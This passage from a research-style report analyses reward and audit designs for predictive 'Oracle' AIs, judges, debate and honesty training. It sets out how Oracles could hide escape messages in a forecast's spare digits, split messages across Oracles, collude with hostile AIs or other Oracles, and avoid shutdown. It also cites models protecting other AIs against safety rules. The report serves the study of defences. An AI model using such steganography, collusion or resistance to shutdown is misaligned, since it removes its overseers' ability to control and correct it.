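where |L| is the number of shares and r is the chosen share's final rank. With 26 shares, the winner earns 1, the third-placed share earns 0.92 and the last earns 0.

The list removes the escape message but not the incentive to steer. Suppose the Oracle earns 1 if the company it names does best, and that with no answer A has a 40% chance of doing best and B has 35%. If naming either company adds ten percentage points to its chance, the Oracle names A, as it should. If investors react more strongly to B, so that naming it adds thirty points instead of ten, the Oracle names B and earns 0.65 on average. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer when the Oracle stays silent is still the best when people read its answer. The question about A and B has this property only in the first case. This design works worst on questions where naming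 an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

Questions about things that already exist therefore work well. In one entry in *Contest*, the Oracle must identify the most serious bug in a computer program by choosing from a list that combines every location in the code with a few types of bug. Experts search the chosen location, and the reward depends on what they find. The Oracle's answer cannot create a bug there. The correct answer is also nearly settled already, so an honest Oracle could earn close to the maximum.

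When a question has no obvious right answer, people can reward the Oracle by comparing its choice with a random one. For example, they can fund both the research project it recommends and one chosen at random, then base the reward on how much better the recommended project turns out. The judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective, so this design is more flexible than the counterfactual Oracle, but the judges' mistakes can distort the reward.

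### A reward from an AI that does not exist yet

In 2019 a participant in *Contest* noticed that an unread answer can still bring a reward from somebody other than the designers. Armstrong then worked out several cases. The simplest involves a counterfactual Oracle and a hostile AI that would appear anyway before the Oracle's forecast falls due:

1. The Oracle puts a message in its answer that would help people build the hostile AI sooner.
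2. By chance, the system erases the answer, so the message has no effect. The hostile AI appears later, as it would have done in any case.
3. The AI finds the stored answer and sees the message. It then makes the forecast come true, or takes over the scoring program, so that the Oracle gets the maximum reward.
4. If the system hadn't erased the answer, people would have read the message and built the AI early.

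The Oracle gains if its answer is erased, and the AI gains if it isn't. The Oracle only needs to predict that the AI will behave this way, but the AI has to be willing to accept a loss in the actual world so that it would have done better in one that never came about. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, and a hostile AI might not do it.

If forecasts overlap in time, the arrangement can reach further back. The AI that appears early can reward an Oracle that existed before it did, and that Oracle's message makes the AI appear even earlier. This can repeat along a chain of Oracles.

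An honest Oracle can also pass on a dangerous message without any deal. One entrant asks for the message he would write to himself in a week. If a hostile AI takes over during that week and writes the message instead, an accurate forecast contains the AI's text. A small reward gap doesn't protect against this because the Oracle is already answering honestly.

### How much an outsider can add

Armstrong remarked that sending a message might reduce the Oracle's reward very little, because the Oracle could hide the message in the least significant digits of a forecast. Suppose an Oracle reports probabilities to six decimal places. By the earlier calculations on misreporting, changing the last three digits lowers its expected quadratic score by less than 0.000001. Those digits can carry about ten bits, which is far too few for the design of an AI, but a thousand such forecasts could carry about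 1,200 characters of text.

Let c be the accuracy the Oracle gives up by including a message, H its honest reward and M the maximum. If the outsider pays, the Oracle gets M, and if not, it gets H − c. The break-even probability is then

c/(M − H + c)

The table gives the chance of payment above which the message is worthwhile, for M = 1.

| Honest reward after an erasure | Message costs 0.000001 | Message costs 0.01 | Message costs 0.1 |
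|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.001% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

An Oracle that already earns 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 from an outsider, so it needs to be almost sure of getting that extra reward before it spoils an answer. But a message that barely lowers its own reward can be worth sending even when the outsider is very unlikely to reward it, however small the possible gain. Designers therefore also need to make sending a message lower the Oracle's reward by more, for example by rounding every forecast to a whole percentage before anyone scores or reads it. That leaves 101 possible answers, or less than seven bits.

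The table assumes that the outsider can only add to the reward. An AI that controls the outcome or the scoring program could also give honest answers nothing, and a near-maximal honest reward protects against bribes but not against this threat. Suppose the AI appears with probability q whatever the Oracle says, and then gives a reward of 1 for a message and 0 for an honest answer. If sending a message lowers the Oracle's reward by c when the AI doesn't appear, the Oracle gains on average by sending one whenever q exceeds c/(1 + c), regardless of H. When c is 0.01, this threshold is about 1%, even if honesty otherwise earns 0.999.

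### Rewards for answers that people read

The counterfactual design assumes that no reward can reach the Oracle once it has shut down. That assumption might fail if the reward is a number in a file and the Oracle maximizes the number's final value, because a released AI could later edit the file.

Rare erasures then work against the designer. With ε = 1% and an honest reward of 0.99 after an erasure, the Oracle expects only 0.0099 from honesty. An outsider who could give a reward of 1 for a read answer would be offering about a hundred times as much. Even an answer that was pure manipulation, and earned nothing after an erasure, would match the expected reward for honesty if it had a 1% chance of success. An answer with a hidden message that lowered the accuracy reward by 0.01 would need only about a 0.01% chance, compared with 50% if the outsider could give rewards only after an erasure.

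More frequent erasure narrows the difference, but people then lose more answers. The system can avoid that loss by instead giving a reward of 1 for every answer that people are going to read, whatever it contains. The Oracle's best answer stays the same, because it cannot affect the random draw. Its expected honest reward rises from 0.0099 to 0.9999, and an outsider who can give at most 1 cannot improve on the reward for read answers. The flat reward has to be final, or an outsider could threaten to take it back, and the learning program has to ignore this reward. Giving no reward for read answers also gives the Oracle a reason to tamper with the draw to get its answer erased, and the flat reward nearly eliminates that reason.

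### Deals between Oracles

Two Oracles might create a hostile AI that would not otherwise exist. In Armstrong's second case, two counterfactual Oracles have separate random draws to decide whether their answers are erased, and each includes in its answer the design for an AI that would reward the other. If the system erases the first Oracle's answer, people will probably still read the second's and build the AI, which would then reward the first Oracle. Each Oracle helps the other when its own answer is read, which is when it has no reward of its own at stake.

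Armstrong showed that an Oracle may still send a message when it considers only the direct effects of its own answer, even though the message would otherwise help only the other Oracle. Suppose the second Oracle has committed itself to sending a message, and the resulting AI will reward the first only if its stored answer contains one too. The first Oracle then has its own reason to send a message. With an honest reward of 0.99, an erasure rate of 1% and a 1% chance that readers build the AI, the message adds about 0.0001 to the first Oracle's expected reward after an erasure. If including the message lowers that reward by only 0.000001, the Oracle gains by sending it.

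Low-bandwidth Oracles can cooperate by splitting a message. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, designers trust any message of up to five bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half may be harmless, but the two together could be an escape message that brings both Oracles the maximum reward. As a precaution, the designers can check, reward and shut down the first Oracle before starting the second, but only if they can verify the first half of the answer separately.

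Hudson's zero-sum scoring works when the Oracles' only rewards are their scores, but it doesn't prevent any of this, because an outsider can reward both Oracles at once. AIs might also cooperate without a reward. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions current models that break safety rules to protect other AIs, and suggests that they might do so because they imitate human drives.

### Early rewards that a shutdown cancels

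One of Armstrong's remedies makes an outsider's offer arrive late and puts everything the Oracle has already earned at risk. The Oracle forecasts some quantity for each day of the coming year. After an erasure, it earns a daily reward for accuracy, with each reward counting for less than the last. The rewards become final only at the end of the year, and a shutdown before then cancels them all.

Suppose each day's reward counts for 0.9 times the previous day's, the most the Oracle can earn in a day is 1, and honest accuracy earns 0.9. Over the year an honest Oracle collects

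0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9

A hostile AI that takes control on day 30 can raise the daily reward from 0.9 to 1 from then on. By that time a day's reward counts for only 0.9³⁰, or about 4% of its initial value, so the improvement is worth

0.1 × 0.9³⁰ × 10 ≈ 0.042

Cooperating brings 9.042 if all goes well and nothing if people shut the Oracle down. So the offer is not worth taking if cooperating raises the risk of shutdown from zero to more than 0.042/9.042, or about 0.5%. Without discounting, the threshold would be about 9%.

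| Outsider can pay from | Honest accuracy earns 90% | Honest accuracy earns 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Day 7 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Day 30 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| Day 60 | 0.02% | 0.002% |

Together, a high honest reward and steep discounting make even a slight risk of shutdown a sufficient deterrent. Armstrong also thought it might be easier to protect a shutdown system from a hostile outside AI than from the AI it is meant to control. The outside AI would have to seize control quickly and then keep people away from the Oracle's off switch for the rest of the year.

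The remedy depends on a firm cap on reward. If the outsider could give the Oracle a reward of 100 a day from day 30, the risk of shutdown would have to exceed 82%. Discounting also weakens the incentive to forecast the later days well, since accuracy on day 60 counts less than 0.2% as much as accuracy at the start. An Oracle that would lose everything in a shutdown also has a reason to avoid one, even if it has made no deal. After an erasure, its answer can't persuade anybody to leave it running, but this motive would be a serious drawback in a design where people read the answers.

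### Other ways to prevent a deal

If an Oracle's forecast falls due within minutes, a hostile AI has only those minutes to appear, take over and reward the Oracle. Armstrong saw this as a reason to allow longer answers when the horizon is shorter. Setting a single date that no Oracle's forecast may extend past would also break a chain of messages. One suggestion in *Contest* is to stop using Oracles for N days whenever an N-day forecast is erased, and to compensate the people who lose their answers from a kind of insurance fund. A stricter rule against ever running two Oracles with overlapping forecasts would need worldwide agreement, and users would be tempted to break it.

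Under joint erasure, an Oracle earns a reward only if the system erases its answer along with those of all other Oracles that report before its forecast falls due. If ten Oracles each had a separate 1% chance of erasure, all ten answers would be erased together about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so the Oracles have to share one draw that erases all their answers 1% of the time. The designers also have to know about every relevant Oracle, including their competitors'. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that if people respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, the first will forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer.

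Armstrong also designed an Oracle that reasons as if no deal were possible. It first supposes that it will give a default answer, such as a blank, and works out what every other agent would do. It then holds their behaviour fixed and chooses the answer that earns it the most. Another Oracle would gain nothing by sending a message to one that gives a blank answer, so Armstrong's Oracle expects the other to answer honestly and does the same.

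This fails if the other Oracle has committed beforehand to sending its message whatever happens, or can convincingly pretend that it has, because the first Oracle then treats that as a fact and gains by cooperating. The first Oracle also reasons from a false picture of the world, because it assumes that others respond to an answer it may not give. Armstrong warned that an agent of this kind would want to replace itself with a successor that reasons differently, so designers would have to make sure that training did not remove the restriction.

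### Oracles that might be in a simulation

All these remedies assume that the Oracle can tell a real question from a simulated one. A powerful AI could run many simulations of the Oracle's situation and reward the simulated copies for sending a message. An Oracle that can't tell the difference may give the answer that earns reward in the simulations. Wei Dai lists this among the problems that the counterfactual design leaves open. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls it "anthropic capture" and argues that asking a predictor to assume something very unlikely makes it give more weight to the possibility that its situation isn't what it seems.

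An erasure is this kind of unlikely event. Suppose the Oracle thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is in a simulation that gives a reward of 1 for a message and nothing for honesty. If real erasures happen 0.01% of the time, the simulated reward outweighs any reward the designers could offer, and the Oracle would give up its whole reward for honesty to send the message. If they happen 10% of the time, the Oracle would give up only about 0.01 in accuracy. Frequent erasure therefore protects against messages that spoil the answer, but not against messages hidden in spare digits. A high reward for honesty doesn't help, because whoever runs the simulation decides how honesty is rewarded there.

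Designers might try to build an Oracle that ignores the possibility that it is being simulated. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers this difficult in a system that only predicts, and suspects it would require training something more like an agent. It is hard to say how serious the problem is, because that depends on how much weight a trained model would give to this possibility and on whether anybody would bother to run the simulations.

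### Predictors with no reward to increase

More recent proposals keep the counterfactual question but drop the reward for what happens after an answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would be asked for the probability of an event assuming that the system deletes the answer. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. Random erasure avoids this problem because some answers really are erased. The proposal also uses a second copy of the AI to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would do harm.

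In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the design further. They train a predictor on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens as a result of its answers may influence that training or the choice between versions of the predictor. It can still forecast what would follow if people read a particular answer. Where several answers would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses between them using criteria that people can inspect.

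If the Oracle gets no reward for later events, an outsider has no reward to increase, unless training happens to produce a predictor with its own goals. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by multiplying the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well by how far training could increase that share. They expect both quantities to be small, based on plausibility arguments rather than measurements. Their guarantee also covers only a single predictor, and they leave several interacting predictors to future work.

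## Setting audits and penalties when judges make mistakes

An audit is a later check of an answer that takes more resources than the first judgment and carries a penalty if the answer fails. Earlier sections showed that adding a fixed reward to the accuracy score protects honesty only if the Oracle loses that reward when a deviation from honesty fails. Audits are the obvious way to impose that loss.

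Suppose the designers give the Oracle a reward of 9 plus its quadratic score, but nothing if an audit exposes a deviation. On a fifty-fifty question, an honest Oracle expects 9.75 out of a possible 10. If audits expose every deviation that fails, a deviation needs a 97.5% chance of success (9.75/10) to match the expected reward for honesty. Under the quadratic score alone, it would need only a 75% chance, even if every failed deviation scored 0.

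Real audits miss things. If they expose a failed deviation with probability a, and a failure they miss still collects the 9, the break-even probability is

1 − 0.25/(1 + 9a)

This comes to 75% without audits, 87% if they expose one failure in ten, and 95% if they expose half.

Audits can also expose deviations that succeed. For example, an auditor might notice that a forecast of falling prices came true because the Oracle had worded it to frighten traders. A deviation that is otherwise certain to succeed earns 10 if the audit misses it and 0 if the audit catches it, so honesty earns more on average once the chance of exposure exceeds 2.5%. If only the quadratic score were at stake, the chance would have to exceed 25%. Combining base pay with audits therefore gives some protection against such deviations, which a small reward gap alone can't provide. But it doesn't protect against an escape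 that puts the Oracle's reward beyond the auditors' control.

Auditors may also fail honest answers by mistake. If they fail 5% of honest answers, the honest reward drops to about 9.26 and the chance of exposing a deviation has to exceed about 7.4%.

A larger base reward makes accuracy matter less. A misreport of 0.1 still lowers the expected quadratic score by 0.01, but that is now a thousandth of the range instead of a hundredth, so a slight flaw in the audits can outweigh it. Suppose that overstating confidence by 0.1 makes a report look more convincing and so lowers the risk of a mistaken audit failure by 0.2 percentage points. The Oracle then gains about 0.02 in expected base reward and loses 0.01 in expected accuracy score.

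### Wages high enough to make dismissal costly

Employers have a similar problem with workers they cannot watch all the time. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) considers workers who either make an effort or shirk, and employers who catch shirkers only some of the time and dismiss those they catch. If a dismissed worker could immediately find another job at the same wage, he would lose nothing and everybody would shirk. Employers therefore raise wages, which leads them to hire fewer workers. This creates unemployment, so a dismissed worker goes without a wage until he finds another job.

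In their model, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

rV + (r + b + k)e/k

where V is the lifetime value of being unemployed, r is the interest rate, b is the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, e is the cost of making an effort, and k is the rate at which employers catch a shirker. To see how much k matters, take V = 0, e = 1 and r + b = 0.1 a year. If employers catch a shirker after one year on average, the wage has to be 1.1. If it takes them ten years, it has to be 2, and if it takes fifty, 6.

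Base pay works like the extra wage, because it raises what the Oracle stands to lose by deviating without raising what it can gain. Designers can choose between more audits and more base pay, just as employers in the model can choose between closer supervision and higher wages. Designers have one advantage over employers, which is that they can increase the reward number for free.

A dismissed worker loses years of future wages, but an Oracle whose reward depends only on the current question has no later reward to lose. So the designers have to withhold the reward for that question until the audit is over, which could take months if the auditors have to wait for events to happen.

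Shapiro and Stiglitz also discuss performance bonds, deposits that workers forfeit if their employer catches them shirking. But the employer can keep the deposit by falsely claiming that the worker shirked, and outsiders can't easily check. This temptation seems weaker for developers, who gain nothing by withholding reward points. It would return if they rewarded AIs with money or computing time.

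### Why audits leave some exaggeration

Slight exaggerations in a forecast are hard to catch. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the earlier model of influence, in which the true probability starts at p and moves a fraction α (the "drift") of the way towards the forecast. The further the forecast is from p, the more likely it is to fail an audit, and a failed audit carries a penalty of c. As long as α is below 1, p is also the only self-fulfilling forecast, so it is the honest report.

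Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule and any finite penalty, the honest report is best only if p is 0%, 50% or 100%. A tiny exaggeration barely increases the audit risk or the loss of accuracy, so the gain from steering the event outweighs both.

For the quadratic score, if the chance of failing the audit equals the square of the distance from p, and c is greater than 2α − 1, the best report is

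p + α(2p − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside 0 to 1. Take a drift of 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.7. Exaggerating by x then gains 0.2x from the score and loses cx² in expected penalties, so the Oracle does best by exaggerating by 0.1/c.

| Penalty for failing the audit | Best report | True probability after the report | Gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
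| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.705 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.7005 | 0.0001 |

This is tolerable because a penalty ten times the range of the score reduces the error to half a percentage point, even though an exaggeration of one point fails the audit only one time in 10,000.

Chan also shows how to make exact honesty the Oracle's best strategy. The designer gives the Oracle the same reward whatever happens, minus the expected audit penalty. The Oracle no longer gains anything by steering the event, so any positive penalty is enough.

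This means relying entirely on the audit, and Chan admits that the audit in his model must somehow respond to how far the forecast is from the true probability. In practice, a wrong forecast may look just as plausible as the right one. It is also unclear which probability the auditors should compare the forecast with. If they use the true probability, they also penalize honest mistakes, but if they use the Oracle's own belief, the Oracle has no reason to find out anything.

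Chan proves a similar result for a model in which confident forecasts make events less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because a forecaster has called the election for her. That result seems less worrying, because the "honest" report in that model is the probability before the announcement, and the announcement makes it false.

A different kind of audit could also make exact honesty optimal. Suppose the auditors compare each answer with a record of the Oracle's own working, and have a 2% chance of detecting any discrepancy, however small. In the example above, the Oracle can gain at most 0.06 by exaggerating, which it does by reporting 100%. With a penalty above 3, the expected penalty is therefore larger than the gain from any exaggeration. This works only if the record shows what the Oracle really believes.

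### Judges who believe the wrong answer

Judging error is the share of questions on which the judge is wrong. On those questions, an Oracle can earn more by repeating the judge's opinion than by telling the truth (see the first section). For example, if the judge gives a reward of 1 for answers he believes and 0 for others, the Oracle earns 1 for repeating his mistake and 0 for the correct answer.

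Now suppose that auditors establish the truth on a random share a of the questions. There they replace the judge's payment with 1 for a true answer and −P for a false one. On a question that the judge has got wrong, an honest answer earns a on average. The answer that the judge believes earns

(1 − a) − aP

Honest answers earn more than false ones when the fraction of answers audited, a, is greater than 1/(2 + P), where P is the penalty. The auditors therefore have to check more than half of the answers with no penalty, more than 10% with a penalty of 8, and more than 1% with a penalty of 98. Adding 8 to every reward doesn't change the Oracle's choices, so a penalty of 8 works the same as a base reward of 8 that the Oracle loses when an audit catches a false answer.

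The calculation assumes that the Oracle is certain of the answer and that auditors never make mistakes. If auditors reach the right answer with probability s on the questions that fool the judge, the audit rate has to exceed

1/[1 + (2s − 1)(1 + P)]

The same formula applies if the auditors are perfect but the Oracle assigns only probability s to being right and the judge being wrong.

| Penalty P | s = 100% | s = 90% | s = 60% |
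|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 8 | 10% | 12% | 36% |
| 98 | 1% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

When s is 50%, no audit rate below 100% is enough, whatever the penalty. If auditors share the judge's mistake more than half the time, a larger penalty makes honesty less attractive. And if the Oracle can tell which questions will also fool the auditors, it can repeat the judge's opinion on those questions without risk. Finding auditors who make different mistakes from the judge therefore matters more than making the penalty severe.

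Severe penalties also fall on honest mistakes. With P = 8, an Oracle that is 85% sure of its answer expects to lose 0.35 in an audit, so it would decline to answer if it could. Designers can avoid this by asking for probabilities and having the auditors reward the Oracle with a proper score multiplied by a large number.

### How close rewards can bring truthfulness to the best policy

The 2022 forum discussion that produced the batch tests was about whether better rewards could solve the problem of fallible judges. The researcher whose post started it expected an honest model to earn significantly less than one that said whatever brought the most reward, because people have large blind spots and biases. A commenter replied that the gap depends on how people assign rewards, and that a clever scheme might make truthful answers earn close to the maximum.

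The commenter began with a scheme that does not work, in which the Oracle's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to its answer. If the judge gives the truth a 5% chance and a falsehood 95%, the truth earns −3.0 and the falsehood −0.05.

A more promising idea was to train only on questions whose answers the judges are extremely sure about. In the first section's example, an honest Oracle earned 0.95 because the judge was wrong about 5% of the questions. If judges are wrong about only 0.1% of the questions they are sure about, an honest Oracle would earn 0.999. But the Oracle would get no training on subjects people are unsure about, which are presumably the ones they most want its help with. The commenter thought this might make it infeasible for the Oracle to learn about those subjects.

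Even then, 0.999 gives less protection than it appears to, because it is an average over all the questions and the Oracle chooses each answer separately. If the Oracle thinks the judge is more than 50% likely to be wrong about a particular question, it earns more by repeating his opinion. The threshold is 50% rather than 99.9% because honesty no longer earns nearly the maximum on that question. Restricting the questions makes such cases rarer but doesn't reduce the Oracle's incentive to repeat the judge's opinion when they occur.

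The commenter also doubted that training would easily produce a truthful model. Questions in ordinary language use fuzzy human concepts. To answer them correctly, a model has to learn how people understand the world, and it needs the same knowledge to exploit people's mistakes.

The post's author agreed that the problem did not look impossible and was worth working on quantitatively. Besides choosing easy questions, she suggested giving judges AI assistants or having them listen to debates, developing tools to correct people's biases, and checking whether different versions of the AI give the same answer to a question. She expected these measures to narrow the gap in reward between honest and dishonest strategies without closing it. Some strategies that are dishonest at least some of the time would probably still earn more. But a narrower gap, together with other advances such as better ways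 of inspecting a model's internal workings, might be enough for training to favour honesty overall.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that even judges who made no mistakes during training would not guarantee an honest Oracle. They count an answer as honest if the AI considers it the most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the judge would consider the most probable.

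One theorem covers judges whose mistakes in training follow a pattern the AI can learn. In that case, every AI that maximises the reward under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. The other theorem covers judges who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator then earn the same reward in training, so a training method that depends only on the AI's performance may produce either.

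Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels every training example correctly. The AI might learn to recognise correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it was given code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem about error-free training shows only that such training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. It also does not rule out training methods that use information beyond behaviour. Friedl and colleagues mention research on predicting a language model's beliefs from its internal activity, which might give designers something else to reward.

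The theorem about learnable mistakes assumes that the judge rewards whatever answer he considers most likely. Random audits with a large enough penalty can make a true answer earn more than a false one even where the judge is wrong. The theorem's conclusion should then hold only for mistakes that the auditors share.

The Alignment Research Center, which formulated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021, looked for ways to favour the honest model. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains several of them with the example of an AI that guards a diamond and a "reporter" that must say whether the diamond is still there. In one proposal, which resembles an audit, a skilled operator stages thefts that would fool any observer, for instance by taping a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, and labels them correctly because she knows what happened. A reporter that says what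 an observer would believe gets those cases wrong. The Center objected that the reporter could learn to predict which tricks the operator is likely to know. It would then match an honest reporter in every case she staged and fail only on tricks beyond her abilities.

Another proposal was to favour simpler reporters. The guard already knows where the diamond is, so translating that knowledge ought to be simpler than imitating a person's reasoning. But if the guard represents the diamond atom by atom, translation may be more complicated than imitation. The researchers also considered swapping the guard for one that works on different principles, much as an employer might test a supposed translator of Chinese by playing a recording in Klingon. An honest reporter should be unable to interpret the new guard, while one that only imitates people would answer as before. The researchers found none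 of their proposals entirely satisfactory, but they wanted one that would work in the worst case. A method that fails in the worst case might still make an honest reporter more likely.

### Judges with a bias of their own

A judge may know the right answer and still want to reward a different one. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study this problem with tools economists use to design auctions and contracts. In their model, a person wants an AI's action to match some fact about the world, but the AI prefers to miss by b. The AI's loss is the squared difference between the action and its preferred target.

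For an Oracle, the action might be a sales forecast that it wants to set 10 units too high. A designer who knew this could cancel the bias by deducting 20 from the reward, on the same scale, for every unit in the forecast. For a bias of b units, the deduction is 2b per unit.

The designer does not know the stronger AI's bias, b. A weaker AI monitoring the stronger one might know b, perhaps from reading its reasoning, but the monitor may be biased too. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. Whatever its bias, the monitor prefers the schedule that leads the stronger AI to choose what the person wants, and it doesn't have to know the right answer.

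This is encouraging for designers who worry about a judge's motives, but it does not help with a judge's mistakes, because the model assumes that the monitor sees the stronger AI's bias correctly. Another of their designs pays AIs for accurate reports about one another, then sets each AI's reward to cancel its private interests. This design needs rewards that can grow without limit, because under a cap an AI with a strong enough private interest would still deviate.

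### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to reduce judging error by making the judge's task easier. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, a judge decides between them, and the winner gets the reward. In the form that theorists study most, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, and the opponent picks the weakest one. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The hope is that lying becomes a losing strategy because the opponent can always find the flaw.

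Sometimes the opponent cannot find the false claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debater who claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. He divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so they know that one of his claims is false. But neither can work out which one, and the liar usually wins.

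Their remedy gives the debaters different jobs. A prover splits the claim into parts, and an estimator states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and wins or loses in proportion to the error. Suppose one of ten parts is false and nobody knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, he gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. His average gain is zero, so he can't profit from a flaw that neither debater can locate.

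An honest prover can also lose if his argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a "stable" argument, in which a small chance of error in each part produces only a proportionately small chance of error in the conclusion. They write ρ for the ratio of the second chance to the first. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument with a hundred steps that all have to be right has a ρ of 100. The procedure rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, which is safer than accepting a false one.

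Under these conditions, they prove that a debater who earns close to the best possible reward answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, for an ε that the designer chooses. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.) For ρ = 4, three levels of splitting below the original claim and ε = 1%, the guarantee is 95% accuracy. For this guarantee, the prover has to know the answers to all the parts and the argument has to be stable on all but 0.004% of the questions. Training also has to bring both debaters to within about 0.00004 of their best possible reward, on a scale where the judge's final ruling is worth up to 1. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so debate could work with much less precise training.

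The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the simple claims at the end, though he may have few of them to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that even complex tasks need only a few human judgements. A designer could then audit those few carefully. Systematic errors would still be a danger, however. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite theoretical work showing that such errors could let dishonest debaters win.

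Carro and colleagues measured how often people judge correctly, in experiments with 507 participants. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and each had one true and one false answer. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of the same AI then debated, one for each answer, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

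If winning the debate earned a reward of 1, the side with the true answer would have earned about 0.58 on average and the side with the false answer about 0.42. Honest answers would therefore have earned more than false ones, which they did not with a single adviser, but still much less than the maximum. An Oracle that found a false argument with a 60% chance of persuading a particular judge would expect a higher reward from using it. The topics were chosen to be difficult and the misconceptions were part of the design, so judges would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions.

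Carro and colleagues got the highest human accuracy, 65.3%, from groups whose members voted with different weights. They also found that people's judgements were more reliable when they were very confident after a debate. This suggests auditing the less confident judgements first. Some audits would still have to be random, because otherwise an Oracle could escape them by making its judges confident. Replacing people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

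## Training a language model this way and testing the result

The calculations so far treat reward as an offer that the Oracle considers before answering. When developers train a language model, reward is instead a signal for adjusting the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and the training process makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This works even if the model has no information about the scores. Training leaves the model with whatever habits scored well, which may make it neither honest nor a reward maximiser.

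The experiments closest to the design principle address a modest deviation, bluffing, in which a language model presents a guess as certain. They reward the model for expressing uncertainty instead.

### Why bluffing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

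Some of these errors come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 more on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they also argue that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guesses.

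Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p exceeds t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

The threshold t is also the break-even probability when the rewards are M = 1 for an accepted answer, H = 0 for admitting ignorance and L = −t/(1 − t) for a failed bluff. Admitting ignorance is the best policy below the threshold, even though it earns 0 out of a possible 1, because a failed bluff loses so much. A model that could persuade the grader to accept anything would still gain a full point by bluffing instead of admitting ignorance.

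### A penalty in the prompt and a penalty in training

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this kind of penalty both by describing it to models and by training with it. In the first test, they told eleven leading models that a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. They asked the models to maximise their expected score.

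The models hardly reacted to the penalties. They typically said "I don't know" less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At the highest penalty, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score much higher by answering nothing. These models did not behave as if they were weighing the rewards and penalties, though newer ones may respond more sensibly.

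Training with the penalty worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models trained with a penalty abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones.

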